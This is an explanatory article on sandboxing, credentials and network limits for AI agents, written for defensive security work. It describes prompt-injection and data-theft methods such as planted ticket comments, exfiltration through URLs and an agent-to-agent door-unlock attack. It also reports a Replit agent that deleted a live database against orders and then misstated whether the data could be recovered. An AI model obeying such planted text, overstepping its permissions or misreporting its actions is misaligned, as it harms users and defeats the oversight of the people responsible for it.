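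The layer that protects the project folder depends on the developer's choices. By default, Docker's run command gives the agent read and write access to the current folder, which leaves "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and its changes reach the developer's computer only when the developer fetches them, though the agent can still read the original folder, including any password files in it. The developer can also choose not to share any folder.

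So even a strong virtual machine may leave the project exposed. Prasakis makes the same compromise in SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. It shares the current folder automatically, and Prasakis lists the agent's ability to read, edit or destroy anything there as an accepted risk.

### Default settings in coding agents

Most of the people in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox had also never considered one, so a product's default settings matter a lot. These defaults differ considerably between Claude Code, Codex and Claude Cowork. The entries for Codex follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026.

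| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation by default | None; the user can switch on a process sandbox | Process sandbox | Virtual machine |
| Where code may write | With the sandbox on: the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders | Folders the user selects |
| What code may read | With the sandbox on: most of the machine, including credential files | Nearly all the user's files | Folders the user selects |
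| What runs outside | File and web tools, hooks, local connectors and exempted commands | Commands that the user or an automatic reviewer lets out | The agent's main loop and local connectors |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, which is surprising given how many permission requests it removed. Without the sandbox, a user depends on those requests or on the classifier that has replaced most of them. If a user turns the sandbox on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. Organizations can require the sandbox and forbid these retries.

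Even when the sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands. Leaving out the file tools seems defensible, since a tool that edits one named file can't start other programs, and the harness can check the file's location before each edit. Leaving out connectors and hooks is harder to justify, because both can run any code with the user's full access. Hooks are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments. Anthropic advises people who want to cover everything to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox of its own. It tells anyone who has turned off permission prompts altogether to do this every time.

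Codex starts with its sandbox on and the network off, and it asks before doing anything that needs more access. In a folder without version control (software that records changes so people can undo them), Codex recommends read-only access. Users can switch the sandbox off, but OpenAI's own managed settings prevent this by allowing only read-only mode and a mode that confines writing to approved folders.

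Claude Code and Codex both let code read a very broad range of files, on the theory that reading a secret does little harm if the code can't send it anywhere. The file limits therefore depend on the network limits. The network limits also depend on the file limits, because code that can change system files might use them to gain network access.

Cowork has the strictest defaults because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Users can share a folder as read-only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could make an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside so that the agent could at least explain the problem, but the code still runs inside the virtual machine.

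### Files that other programs run later

An agent can cause code to run just by writing a file, if some other program later treats the file as instructions. Build tools, version control software, code editors and coding agents all do this. These programs usually run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, perhaps days after the agent has finished. Docker advises developers to review an agent's files before using them, as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Some of the files don't show up in the usual list of changes, so the developer has to look for them separately.

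Developers can also protect such files by location. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the agent's own settings, even in a folder where they may otherwise write, because a command could use those settings to give itself more access. Codex makes its settings and the project's version control records read-only. NVIDIA would go further and not let users approve such changes, so users would have to make them by hand. But some routine version control commands fail under Claude Code's sandbox because they need to replace a protected file.

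Rules based on file location can't handle every case. In a JavaScript project, the file that lists the required packages also contains the build and test commands. The payment agent has to update the list and has no reason to change the commands, but a location rule can only allow or block edits to the whole file, so someone has to read the change.

### A policy for the payment test

An engineer could write most of these decisions down as a short policy. The format in OpenAI's *Permissions* is similar. Its sample lets commands write in a project, keeps one settings folder read-only, and blocks access to the files where developers often keep passwords. For the payment agent, the policy might be:

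```
machine:      new microVM, deleted after the task
account:      agent
read:         project, language tools
write:        project/payments, project/package.json,
              project/packages, temporary folder
read only:    project/tests, build and editor settings,
              version control hooks, agent settings
no access:    password files
programs:     package installer, test runner
limits:       100 processes, 4 GB memory, 15 minutes per run
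on failure:   refuse to run
```

The first two lines prevent access to the engineer's other files and logins. A microVM is worth the trouble because the tests will run a package written by a stranger. Deleting the microVM afterwards removes anything the package left behind, except changes the engineer chooses to keep.

The agent has `read` permission for the project and the software needed to run it. It has `write` permission for the payment code, the package list, the folder that holds the packages, and some temporary space. The engineer should still review the package list, for the reason above.

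The `read only` line covers files that trusted programs will run later. It also covers the tests, so that the agent can't make the failing test pass by editing it. The `no access` line is necessary because password files often sit inside the project folder. Any passwords the tests need should work nowhere else.

The `programs` line gives the least protection. Both programs can start others, and a test can contain any code, so the line mainly prevents accidents. The `limits` stop a runaway test from using up the machine's resources. Their numbers are guesses that the engineer would adjust after watching a normal run. The last line prevents the tests from running unprotected if the virtual machine fails to start.

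The policy does not limit what the repaired payment code does once the shop starts using it. It will then run on live servers and handle real money, so the colleague who reviews the change has to check the code itself.

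## Access to internal systems

The sandbox protects the engineer's machine from the payment agent, but the ticket the agent has to read is outside the sandbox, in the company's tracker. The tracker gives each request the rights that belong to the credential sent with it. Those rights determine how much damage the agent can do in the tracker, however well the engineer has isolated its code.

A connection to an internal system can let an agent read information, change it and act in someone's name. An agent that can read a mailbox can see years of correspondence, and often the password-reset messages for other accounts. If it can also send from the mailbox, recipients will treat its messages as the owner's. In a code repository, a single accepted change can start an automatic release to customers. A cloud account, which controls rented computers and storage, may let an agent create new credentials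 and so give others access.

Agents usually reach these systems through connectors, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. MCP sets the format of requests and, for connectors on the web, a way to present credentials. It doesn't limit which tools an agent may use or with what input. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that the harness or the connector has to enforce any such limits. A connector on someone else's server also has its own access to the systems behind it, and the agent's owner may know little about that access. Adding a connector means trusting its developer's instructions as well as its code, since the model follows those instructions when it uses the tools.

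### Whose name the agent uses

Security engineers distinguish identity, authentication and authorization, which a login tends to combine. Identity is who is making a request, authentication is the proof of that identity, such as a password or token, and authorization is what that person or program may do. A valid token provides only authentication. If the payment agent uses the engineer's token, it passes authentication as the engineer and gets the engineer's authorization.

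Letting an agent use an engineer's login to the issue tracker is popular because it takes no setup and the agent is rarely refused access. But the agent also gets rights its job doesn't require, and the tracker logs its actions under the engineer's name. If a ticket disappears, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted it. Disabling the login to stop the agent also locks out the engineer.

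An agent with its own account can have narrower rights and its own log entries. But somebody has to create and maintain that account, and it can still end up with too many rights. If forty engineers share the agent, its account needs access to everything any of them might ask about, which is more access than any one of them has. An engineer could then use the agent to read tickets that they aren't allowed to open in the tracker.

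Silverlock's answer, in a design for the network company Cloudflare, is to combine the two sets of rights and keep only the overlap:

rights for this task = what the task needs ∩ what the person may do ∩ what the agent's service may do

An agent can't have access that its user lacks, and the owner of each system can restrict the agent further. A junior engineer who can't open fraud tickets therefore can't open them through the agent, and a senior engineer's agent doesn't automatically get all of that engineer's rights.

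The overlap is easy to define when one person starts one task, but much harder to define when an agent serves a whole team in a shared channel. Silverlock gives an example in which Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. The agent summarizes a discussion using a source only Alice can read, and then Bob asks about it. Answering him leaks the data, but limiting the agent to what both can see makes it less useful to Alice. The agent can also leak data by saving an answer it computed for Alice and reusing it for Bob. Silverlock cites simulated office tasks in which agents violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem. Organizations can keep each person's work separate or limit the agent to the rights everyone shares.

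Agents that operate a web browser normally work inside a session where the user has already logged in. Permissions for individual clicks and keystrokes would be nearly meaningless, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the requests the browser sends to a website. Those requests show what the click would do, if the website's developers supply enough information to interpret them.

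### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the customers' billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

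Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler that overwrote a billing file because a user had named it as the output file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. No one had broken into the system, and every permission check worked correctly. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. He favored capabilities, which are references that name a resource and carry the permission to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user could not have chosen the billing file, because the user had no capability for it.

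Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a customer can write comments in the shop's tracker and adds one telling the agent to copy other customers' tickets into a reply. The customer has no right to read those tickets, but if the agent obeys, the tracker will return them because the agent's credential is valid and the request is permitted. The agent is more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler, which took only a file name from its user, because a model can take a whole new task from any text it reads.

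Least privilege doesn't prevent the confusion, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 attacks on AI products and found breaches of least privilege in several, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

### When one agent calls another

An agent without access to a system can sometimes get another agent to operate it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a household system in which several agents shared a message channel. One agent searched the web, and another could unlock the front door. The search agent came from an outside developer and had hidden instructions to ask for the door to be open before each search. It had no access to the lock, but the lock agent trusted its message and opened the door. A search agent without hidden instructions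 could make the same request after reading an instruction planted on a web page.

The lock agent could identify the agent that sent the message, but it had no reliable way to check whether the homeowner wanted the door open. In a company, a request might pass from an engineer to a coding agent, a testing agent, and then a connector for the live database. The database may receive only the connector's account name, without the engineer's limits.

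An internet standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange partly addresses delegated access. It lets a program swap a broad access token for a narrower one, which can list the current actor and the earlier ones. According to Silverlock, such standards handle one step of delegation better than many. The list of earlier actors is more useful for investigating what happened than for controlling access to the database, unless someone has written a rule about what each chain of actors may do.

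### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's Agent Access Model checks every action against the agent's identity, its task and its accumulated state, meaning a record of the sensitive resources the task has already touched. Permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next. In outline, it works like this:

1. When a task starts, an access engine works out the overlap of rights described above. That becomes the ceiling, and the agent cannot raise it.
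2. A broker issues a credential that names the agent, the person and the task, and expires when the task ends. A thief can't use it without a second key, which the harness keeps away from the model.
3. For each tool call, the harness freezes the complete request, including the recipient and any input that affects how much data it covers. The engine checks that version, and the harness carries out exactly what the engine checked.
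4. If an action returns protected data, the harness holds the data back while the system removes certain abilities from the whole task, such as contacting outside companies. The model gets the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.
5. The task can't regain a lost ability, even with a person's approval. Someone has to start a new task.

Silverlock calls the fourth and fifth steps the Trust Ratchet and illustrates them with an agent that checks a company's accounts each night. The agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team. When the task begins, it also has permission to open support cases with the processor. Once the report arrives, the ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support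 case. The agent tries, but the harness refuses because the agent no longer has access to the support desk. The agent can't send the history out in the summary either, because the summary's fixed format has room only for a status and some totals.

The example is persuasive about security, but the agent loses access to the support desk before it has compared anything, so it can't open a case about a discrepancy it finds. That would take a new task and a separate decision about how much of the protected data to pass along. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless actions and treats those refusals as evidence for improving the next task's permissions.

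The model is a proposal without test results, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network platform that could run it. All the enforcement points depend on one shared record of the task's state. If that record becomes unavailable, they must refuse requests, which is safe but would stop every agent that relies on the record. Silverlock suggests that organizations start with one agent and two changes: a short-lived credential for each task, and enforcement on all its tool calls and outbound connections.

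### Separate reading from writing

Organizations can get much of the benefit without adopting the whole model. The simplest improvement is to grant read and write access separately. An agent that answers questions about sales needs to read the sales table but not to change it. For email, it is useful to separate permission to read, draft and send, since a person can then review a draft and decide whether to send it under their name.

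People sometimes treat "read-only" as a synonym for safe, but it protects only against unwanted changes, not against leaks of salaries or medical records.

Write access also covers actions with very different consequences. In many systems, both commenting on a ticket and deleting it require write access. A harness or connector can narrow that access by offering a tool for commenting but none for deleting. Silverlock calls for logs to record the same distinctions, because an agent that read ten thousand records presents a different problem from one that changed ten thousand.

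### Give the agent a copy

An agent that needs to change data can often work on a copy instead of the live database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers create and run software in a browser. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the old version wouldn't work, but he got the data back.

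The agent didn't need write access to the live database. An agent that is developing an application can test its changes on a copy, and during a freeze it doesn't need to write at all. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it existed only as text in the conversation. The agent's connection still had permission to send the command, so the database accepted it, with no attacker involved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing two changes that enforce such an instruction technically: automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan without changing anything.

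A test copy has to be separate from the live system in practice, with no live passwords or real customers' details. Copies also miss some faults that appear only with real data or traffic, so eventually a person, or a separate program limited to reviewed changes, has to apply the change to the live system.

### Keep the credential outside

A credential proxy lets an agent use a service without holding the key to it. In Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host machine intercepts the agent's requests, adds the key and forwards them. The key stays outside the virtual machine unless the developer puts it there, so code that searches the agent's files and settings won't find it.

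This prevents the key from being stolen but not from being used. The agent, or a malicious package running beside it, can still make any request that the proxy will forward. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other machines, has the same limitation. The private keys stay on the host, where an attacker who controls the sandbox can't copy them, but by default any program in the sandbox can use them through the host to log in or sign something.

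A proxy is therefore much more useful if it also checks the request. A proxy for the tracker could add the key only to requests that read a permitted ticket, and refuse all others. Without this check, the proxy itself becomes a confused deputy, because whoever is inside the sandbox can use its authority.

### Mandatory rules on information flow

Checking each request on its own misses some attacks, because steps that are each permitted can be dangerous in sequence. Reading a web page is harmless, and unlocking a door may be too, but unlocking the door because of something on the page is not. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to enforce rules about such sequences. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the governed programs cannot change.

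Ji and colleagues start from a strict definition of least privilege. For a user's request q, they suppose a minimal set of actions T_q that would fulfill it. An agent exceeds its privilege whenever it takes an action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T_q

Nobody knows T_q in advance, as the SEAgent paper acknowledges, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive that is, and whether its results are private or come from an unverified source. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with the rules. The search agent can't get the door open because one rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path, however many trusted agents lie between them.

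In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks in banking, travel and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in another benchmark, including instructions planted in a reference database, which worked against the unprotected agent 50–80% of the time. There is less evidence on confused deputies, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and worked through the front-door case instead.

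They used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools, to measure how SEAgent affected performance on ordinary work. The scores below are the percentage of tool calls and inputs that matched the correct answer, which can differ from the percentage of tasks completed. In one version of the test, the agent received each task as a single request. In the other, it had to continue a conversation, using SEAgent's memory component to retrieve what it needed from earlier turns.

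| Tools needed | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, unprotected | Conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Two | 79% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| Three or more | 63% | 68% | 67% | 78% |

Across all conversation tasks, SEAgent scored 68.29% and the unprotected agent 72.97%. Ji and colleagues call this a modest difference, which is fair for the average but not for tasks with two tools, where SEAgent lost about a third of the correct calls. The memory component seems a more likely cause of that loss than the rules, which had blocked none of the two-tool tasks in the single-request test. Ji and colleagues also report better results than an unprotected system on tasks with several agents, but they had switched off rule enforcement for that test, so it doesn't measure how the rules affect performance.

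The rules blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues would fix this by labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That would allow both tasks, but it would also reopen a path for planted instructions, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAgent also departs from an old principle of secure design by allowing any action that no rule matches. Saltzer and Schroeder would have refused any action without explicit permission. SEAgent's design assumes that agents exceed their privilege only when someone else's text prompts them to. In Lemkin's case, the path ran from the user through the agent to the database and included no unverified source, so SEAgent's published rules would have allowed the deletion.

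### Programmable policies and separated plans

*Progent* (2025), by Shi, He and colleagues, applies more of its control to individual tool calls. Developers write policies in a small language that can refer to a tool's name and inputs. A policy might allow a payment tool only for known recipients and amounts below $100. It also specifies what happens when a call fails the check, such as returning a refusal to the model. A program outside the model applies the policy the same way every time. Shi, He and colleagues reported that Progent stopped most attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

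Such policies work well for rules that depend on what a request contains. They work less well when the danger lies in where an input came from, and Ji and colleagues criticize most policy systems of this type for examining each tool call in isolation. Someone also has to write a policy for every job. Progent can have a model draft one from the user's request, which saves labor but leaves a model to decide the limits.

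*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that divides work between two models. One takes the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without access to the emails or web pages involved. The other extracts facts from that material but can't call any tools. An instruction planted in the material can't add a step to the program because the model that wrote the program never read it. Software around both models tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before using it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

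A loss of seven percentage points is moderate for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the approach needs tools with clear meanings. It also fits poorly with tasks where the agent must read something before it can plan.

In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL's plan was correct, but an attacker had altered the message, so CaMeL gave access to the attacker's ID. A stricter policy could refuse any ID from a guest's message, but it would also refuse the homeowner's honest request to use one. SEAgent's rule against acting on unverified text would do the same. When a user's request depends on text that someone else can edit, the software has to trust the text, refuse the task or ask the user to confirm the details.

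### The Binance theft

The largest known case involving a company's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the exchange's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer that included a coding test containing malware. On October 20 they used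 that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. They took 233 million XRP in four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

Press coverage of the report leaves out what the AI tool was allowed to do, so identifying its unnecessary permission is partly guesswork. It was most likely the one that let the tool affect other engineers' machines. The remedy would depend on where that permission came from. The tool may have used the permissions of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, in which case that engineer had more access to colleagues' systems than seems necessary. Or it may have had broader permissions of its own and acted as a confused deputy, doing for the attackers what the engineer's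 login could not.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal lists another excessive right, "an over-broad deployment permission", among the conventional steps of the attack. Segal considers the AI tool the only new element. If that's right, narrowing the tool's access might have slowed the attackers but not stopped them, since they had already got into an engineer's computer without it.

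The theft also shows the limits of hiding keys from their users. A day later, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that anyone had leaked the wallets' private keys. The attackers had apparently submitted withdrawals to a service that would sign them, much as code in a sandbox can use a credential it can't read.

Binance immediately suspended deposits and withdrawals. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the exchange then rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. In late November its co-chief executive, Yi He, said that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now give employees only the information their jobs required, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. Binance has also invited three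 outside companies to audit its security. The public account does not link the loosened permissions to the theft, but Binance evidently found narrow access inconvenient while it was adopting AI quickly.

### A right to read one ticket

For the payment agent, the engineer could add a few lines to the policy that governs its code:

```
acting as:    payment-repair agent, for the engineer
tracker:      read ticket 4127, text and comments
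not allowed:  search, linked tickets, attachments, any change
credential:   held by the connector, ends with the task
log:          agent, engineer, task, ticket, result
otherwise:    refuse
```

The `tracker` line has a practical problem, because nobody knows the ticket's number until it appears in the failing test. The harness could take the number from the test file, which is safer than taking it from the agent's request because the code policy already prevents the agent from editing the tests.

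Many trackers grant rights by project and have no credential limited to a single ticket. The connector between the agent and the tracker then has to hold a broader credential and offer the agent a tool, called something like `read_task_ticket`, that takes no input, so the agent can't use it to request a different ticket. The connector has more authority than the agent, but a programmer can check it in an afternoon.

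If ticket 4127 turns out to depend on another ticket, the engineer has to decide whether to grant that one too.

Limiting the agent's access to this ticket protects the other tickets, but it doesn't protect against the ticket's own text, which recommends a package and may have been edited by a customer. If the administrator had labeled the tracker as an unverified outside source, SEAgent's rule would stop the agent from installing anything after reading the ticket. An engineer who wants the test repaired would then have to grant an exception for that package, and should first check who publishes it.

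## Access to outside networks

After the engineer approves the package recommended in ticket 4127, the payment agent still has to download it from a server the company doesn't own. The download requires outbound access, which security engineers also call egress.

A connection to an outside network lets private data out and hostile instructions and programs in. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the cloud version of Codex, warns about both, and about content whose license restricts its use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that agents can also harm outside systems, either by what they do there or by sending too many requests. The owner of a small website has not agreed to serve a thousand agents and has no say in their permissions. Beam's developers therefore control network access with a separate component, which works the same way whether the agent's code runs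 in gVisor or a microVM.

### Reading a page also sends data

A program fetches a web page by sending the page's address to the site that holds it. The address can carry other information, such as words typed into a search box, and websites commonly log every address that visitors request.

A tool that can only fetch web pages can still send data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers exploit this. They trick a model into requesting a URL on their own site with private information added to the end, such as an email address or a document title, and then read that information in the site's log. The user may see nothing, because agents often load images and link previews in the background.

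### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the best-known account of when this becomes dangerous. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The argument is short:

1. Models follow instructions in the text they read, and can't reliably tell whose instructions they are.
2. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can therefore sometimes choose what it does next.
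3. If the agent can read private data, the attacker can have it collect that data.
4. If the agent can also communicate outward, the attacker can have it send the data.

Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. No vendor can do that for people who combine tools from different sources, and even a single connector can make a theft possible. A GitHub connector, for example, could read issues that anyone might have written, access private repositories, and publish proposed changes.

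This kind of theft needs all three parts, so removing any one of them prevents it. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, an agent that reads no untrusted content can't receive the attacker's instructions, and an agent with no way to send data out can't deliver what it collects. Willison prefers removing a part to relying on filters that catch 95% of attacks, because removal works however cleverly the attacker writes.

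Other harms remain in each case. An agent with no private data can still obey a planted instruction to send spam. One that reads only trusted text can still email the wrong file to the wrong person. One that cannot send data out can still delete the project or give its user an answer that an attacker wrote. Ways to send data out are also easy to overlook. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and data could leak when the user opened one.

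Willison considers outbound access the easiest part to remove without making the agent much less useful. That seems right for most office work, since an agent that can't read the user's files or anything written by outsiders can do little.

Anthropic has challenged the first step of the argument. It commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and some caution is reasonable. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If attempts within each scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test was closer to 72 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

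By late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that people should run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound access. Willison also accepted a reader's objection that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's website. The distinction matters for research on models, but network limits would apply to either kind of attack.

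### Splitting a task into stages

Many useful jobs need private data, untrusted content and a network connection. Wang and Zheng note that one sandbox around the whole job can't separate the three, and propose dividing the job into stages with different limits. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network access, and the text is never passed to a stage that does. If the text is on a website, an ordinary download program can fetch it before the reading stage starts. An instruction planted in the text may still take over the model that reads it, but that model can't send anything over the network.

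The stages still have to exchange data, and the attacker can influence what the reading stage passes on because the sandbox doesn't restrict the content of the data sent between stages. It only limits what each stage can do.

CaMeL, which uses one model to plan and another to read, has the same problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planted instruction can still change a value that the plan later uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of the damage this can do in a system that only separates the two models. Alice asks an agent to answer an email using her private notes. The plan is to read both, have the reading model draft a reply, and send it. The email contains a planted instruction, so the reading model copies the notes into the draft, and the plan sends them to the attacker as designed. CaMeL can refuse to send such a reply because it tracks where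 data came from. An attacker who can see the full text of refused requests may still learn something about the notes, but seeing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing.

Developers can also restrict what the reading stage can output. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a defense by Nikolić and colleagues that accepts only yes-or-no answers, numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list. For the payment test, the engineer could list three acceptable packages and have the reading stage report which one the ticket recommends. A customer who had edited the ticket could change the choice but couldn't add a fourth package. A false "yes" might still approve a refund, so the newer system in *Towards Safe Autonomy* checks such answers against trusted evidence before using them.

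Splitting a job works best when someone knows the steps in advance. An agent looking for a bug often reads an error message, searches for it, and decides what to try from the results, so its next request depends on text that strangers wrote. Wang and Zheng leave it to the developer to find a sensible division, and some jobs may not have one.

### Levels of outbound access

The levels below go from strictest to most permissive, except the fourth, which adds limits to the third. Here, a proxy is a program that makes connections for the agent, and a domain is a site's name.

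| Level | Where enforcement happens | Work it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operating system or virtual machine | Jobs whose software and data people installed beforehand | Connectors and other channels outside the sandbox |
| Stored copy of the web | The search provider's servers | Looking up documentation and other stable facts | Planted instructions in the stored pages |
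| Allowlist of domains | A proxy outside the sandbox | Installing packages and using a few known services | Whatever the permitted sites accept or supply |
| Allowlist with limits on method and volume | A proxy that can read the requests | Mostly downloads from known sites | Data in addresses, and secrets small enough to fit |
| Open access | No limit on destinations | Open-ended research and use of any online service | Theft, hostile content and harm to strangers |

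#### No access

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex first runs setup scripts with internet access to install the project's packages, and the agent then works offline by default. Codex removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a hostile package could still steal them during setup, when its installation program runs with both the secrets and the network available.

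A connection that a program opened during setup could stay open after the rule that allowed it ends. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that closes every old connection before the agent's first command.

A network access setting called "None" may not block all outside access. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a "None" level that blocks the session's own network but still lets the agent reach the model, use GitHub through a separate proxy, and call connectors through Anthropic's servers. If someone chooses "None" but leaves an email connector on, the agent can still reach outside networks through that connector.

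#### A stored copy of the web

By default, Codex's search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts browsing in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live requests leave OpenAI's network in this mode, so an attacker can't read a stolen secret in a request log.

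According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, results may be stale or missing in this mode, which also switches off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. Even with the mode on, an instruction planted in a stored page can distort an answer, and connected apps may leak data. Willison liked the design because it is enforced by ordinary software rather than by a model that an attacker could manipulate. He also inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

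OpenAI has a less restrictive rule for everyday use. ChatGPT may automatically fetch a live page if an independent crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address that was public beforehand is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different source or shows the user a warning. Anthropic's comparable rule for Claude's web fetch tool also allowed links found in pages the tool had already fetched. Anthropic removed this exception after a researcher showed in July 2026 that it could leak personal details.

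#### An allowlist of domains

At this level, the sandbox has no direct route to the internet, and all traffic has to go through the proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, the list of allowed domains starts empty. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox because the agent's code might otherwise alter it. Some programs ignore proxy settings, which was the weakness of Wiesen's first Windows prototype. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore adds a firewall rule that rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

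The list has to use domain names because the IP addresses behind them change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes rules based on IP addresses as insufficient for this reason, and *Caging the Agents* lists keeping up with the changes as a practical difficulty. Sandlock looks up each name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result. This stops an attacker from later pointing a permitted name somewhere else, but it also prevents developers from using a wildcard to allow a whole family of names.

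The length of the list of allowed domains matters more than any of this. *Caging the Agents* gives research agents access to three domains, one each for the model, code and the task tracker. *Permission Denied* uses 205, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex has about 70, including those of GitHub, Google and Microsoft. Long lists save developers a lot of trouble, but an agent might be able to send data to any domain on them.

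Even a reputable site can be unsafe to allow if it stores what strangers send it. Programmers need GitHub to download code, but anyone can open an account there and receive uploads, and a filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish the company's account from an attacker's. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing such a broad domain could let data out, and Docker adds that it also lets in whatever other users have posted. In January 2026, Willison reported that researchers had got files out of Claude Cowork through an Anthropic site on its default list of allowed sites.

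One remedy is to permit only particular actions on a site. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the GitHub proxy lets an agent upload code only to the branch it is working on, and limits the built-in GitHub tools to repositories the user has attached. Somebody has to build a separate proxy for each service, so this approach makes sense mainly for the most popular ones.

The filter can also be faulty. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October, researchers at the startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data past its allowlist. At the time of the report, the flaw had not been patched and was not known to have been exploited.

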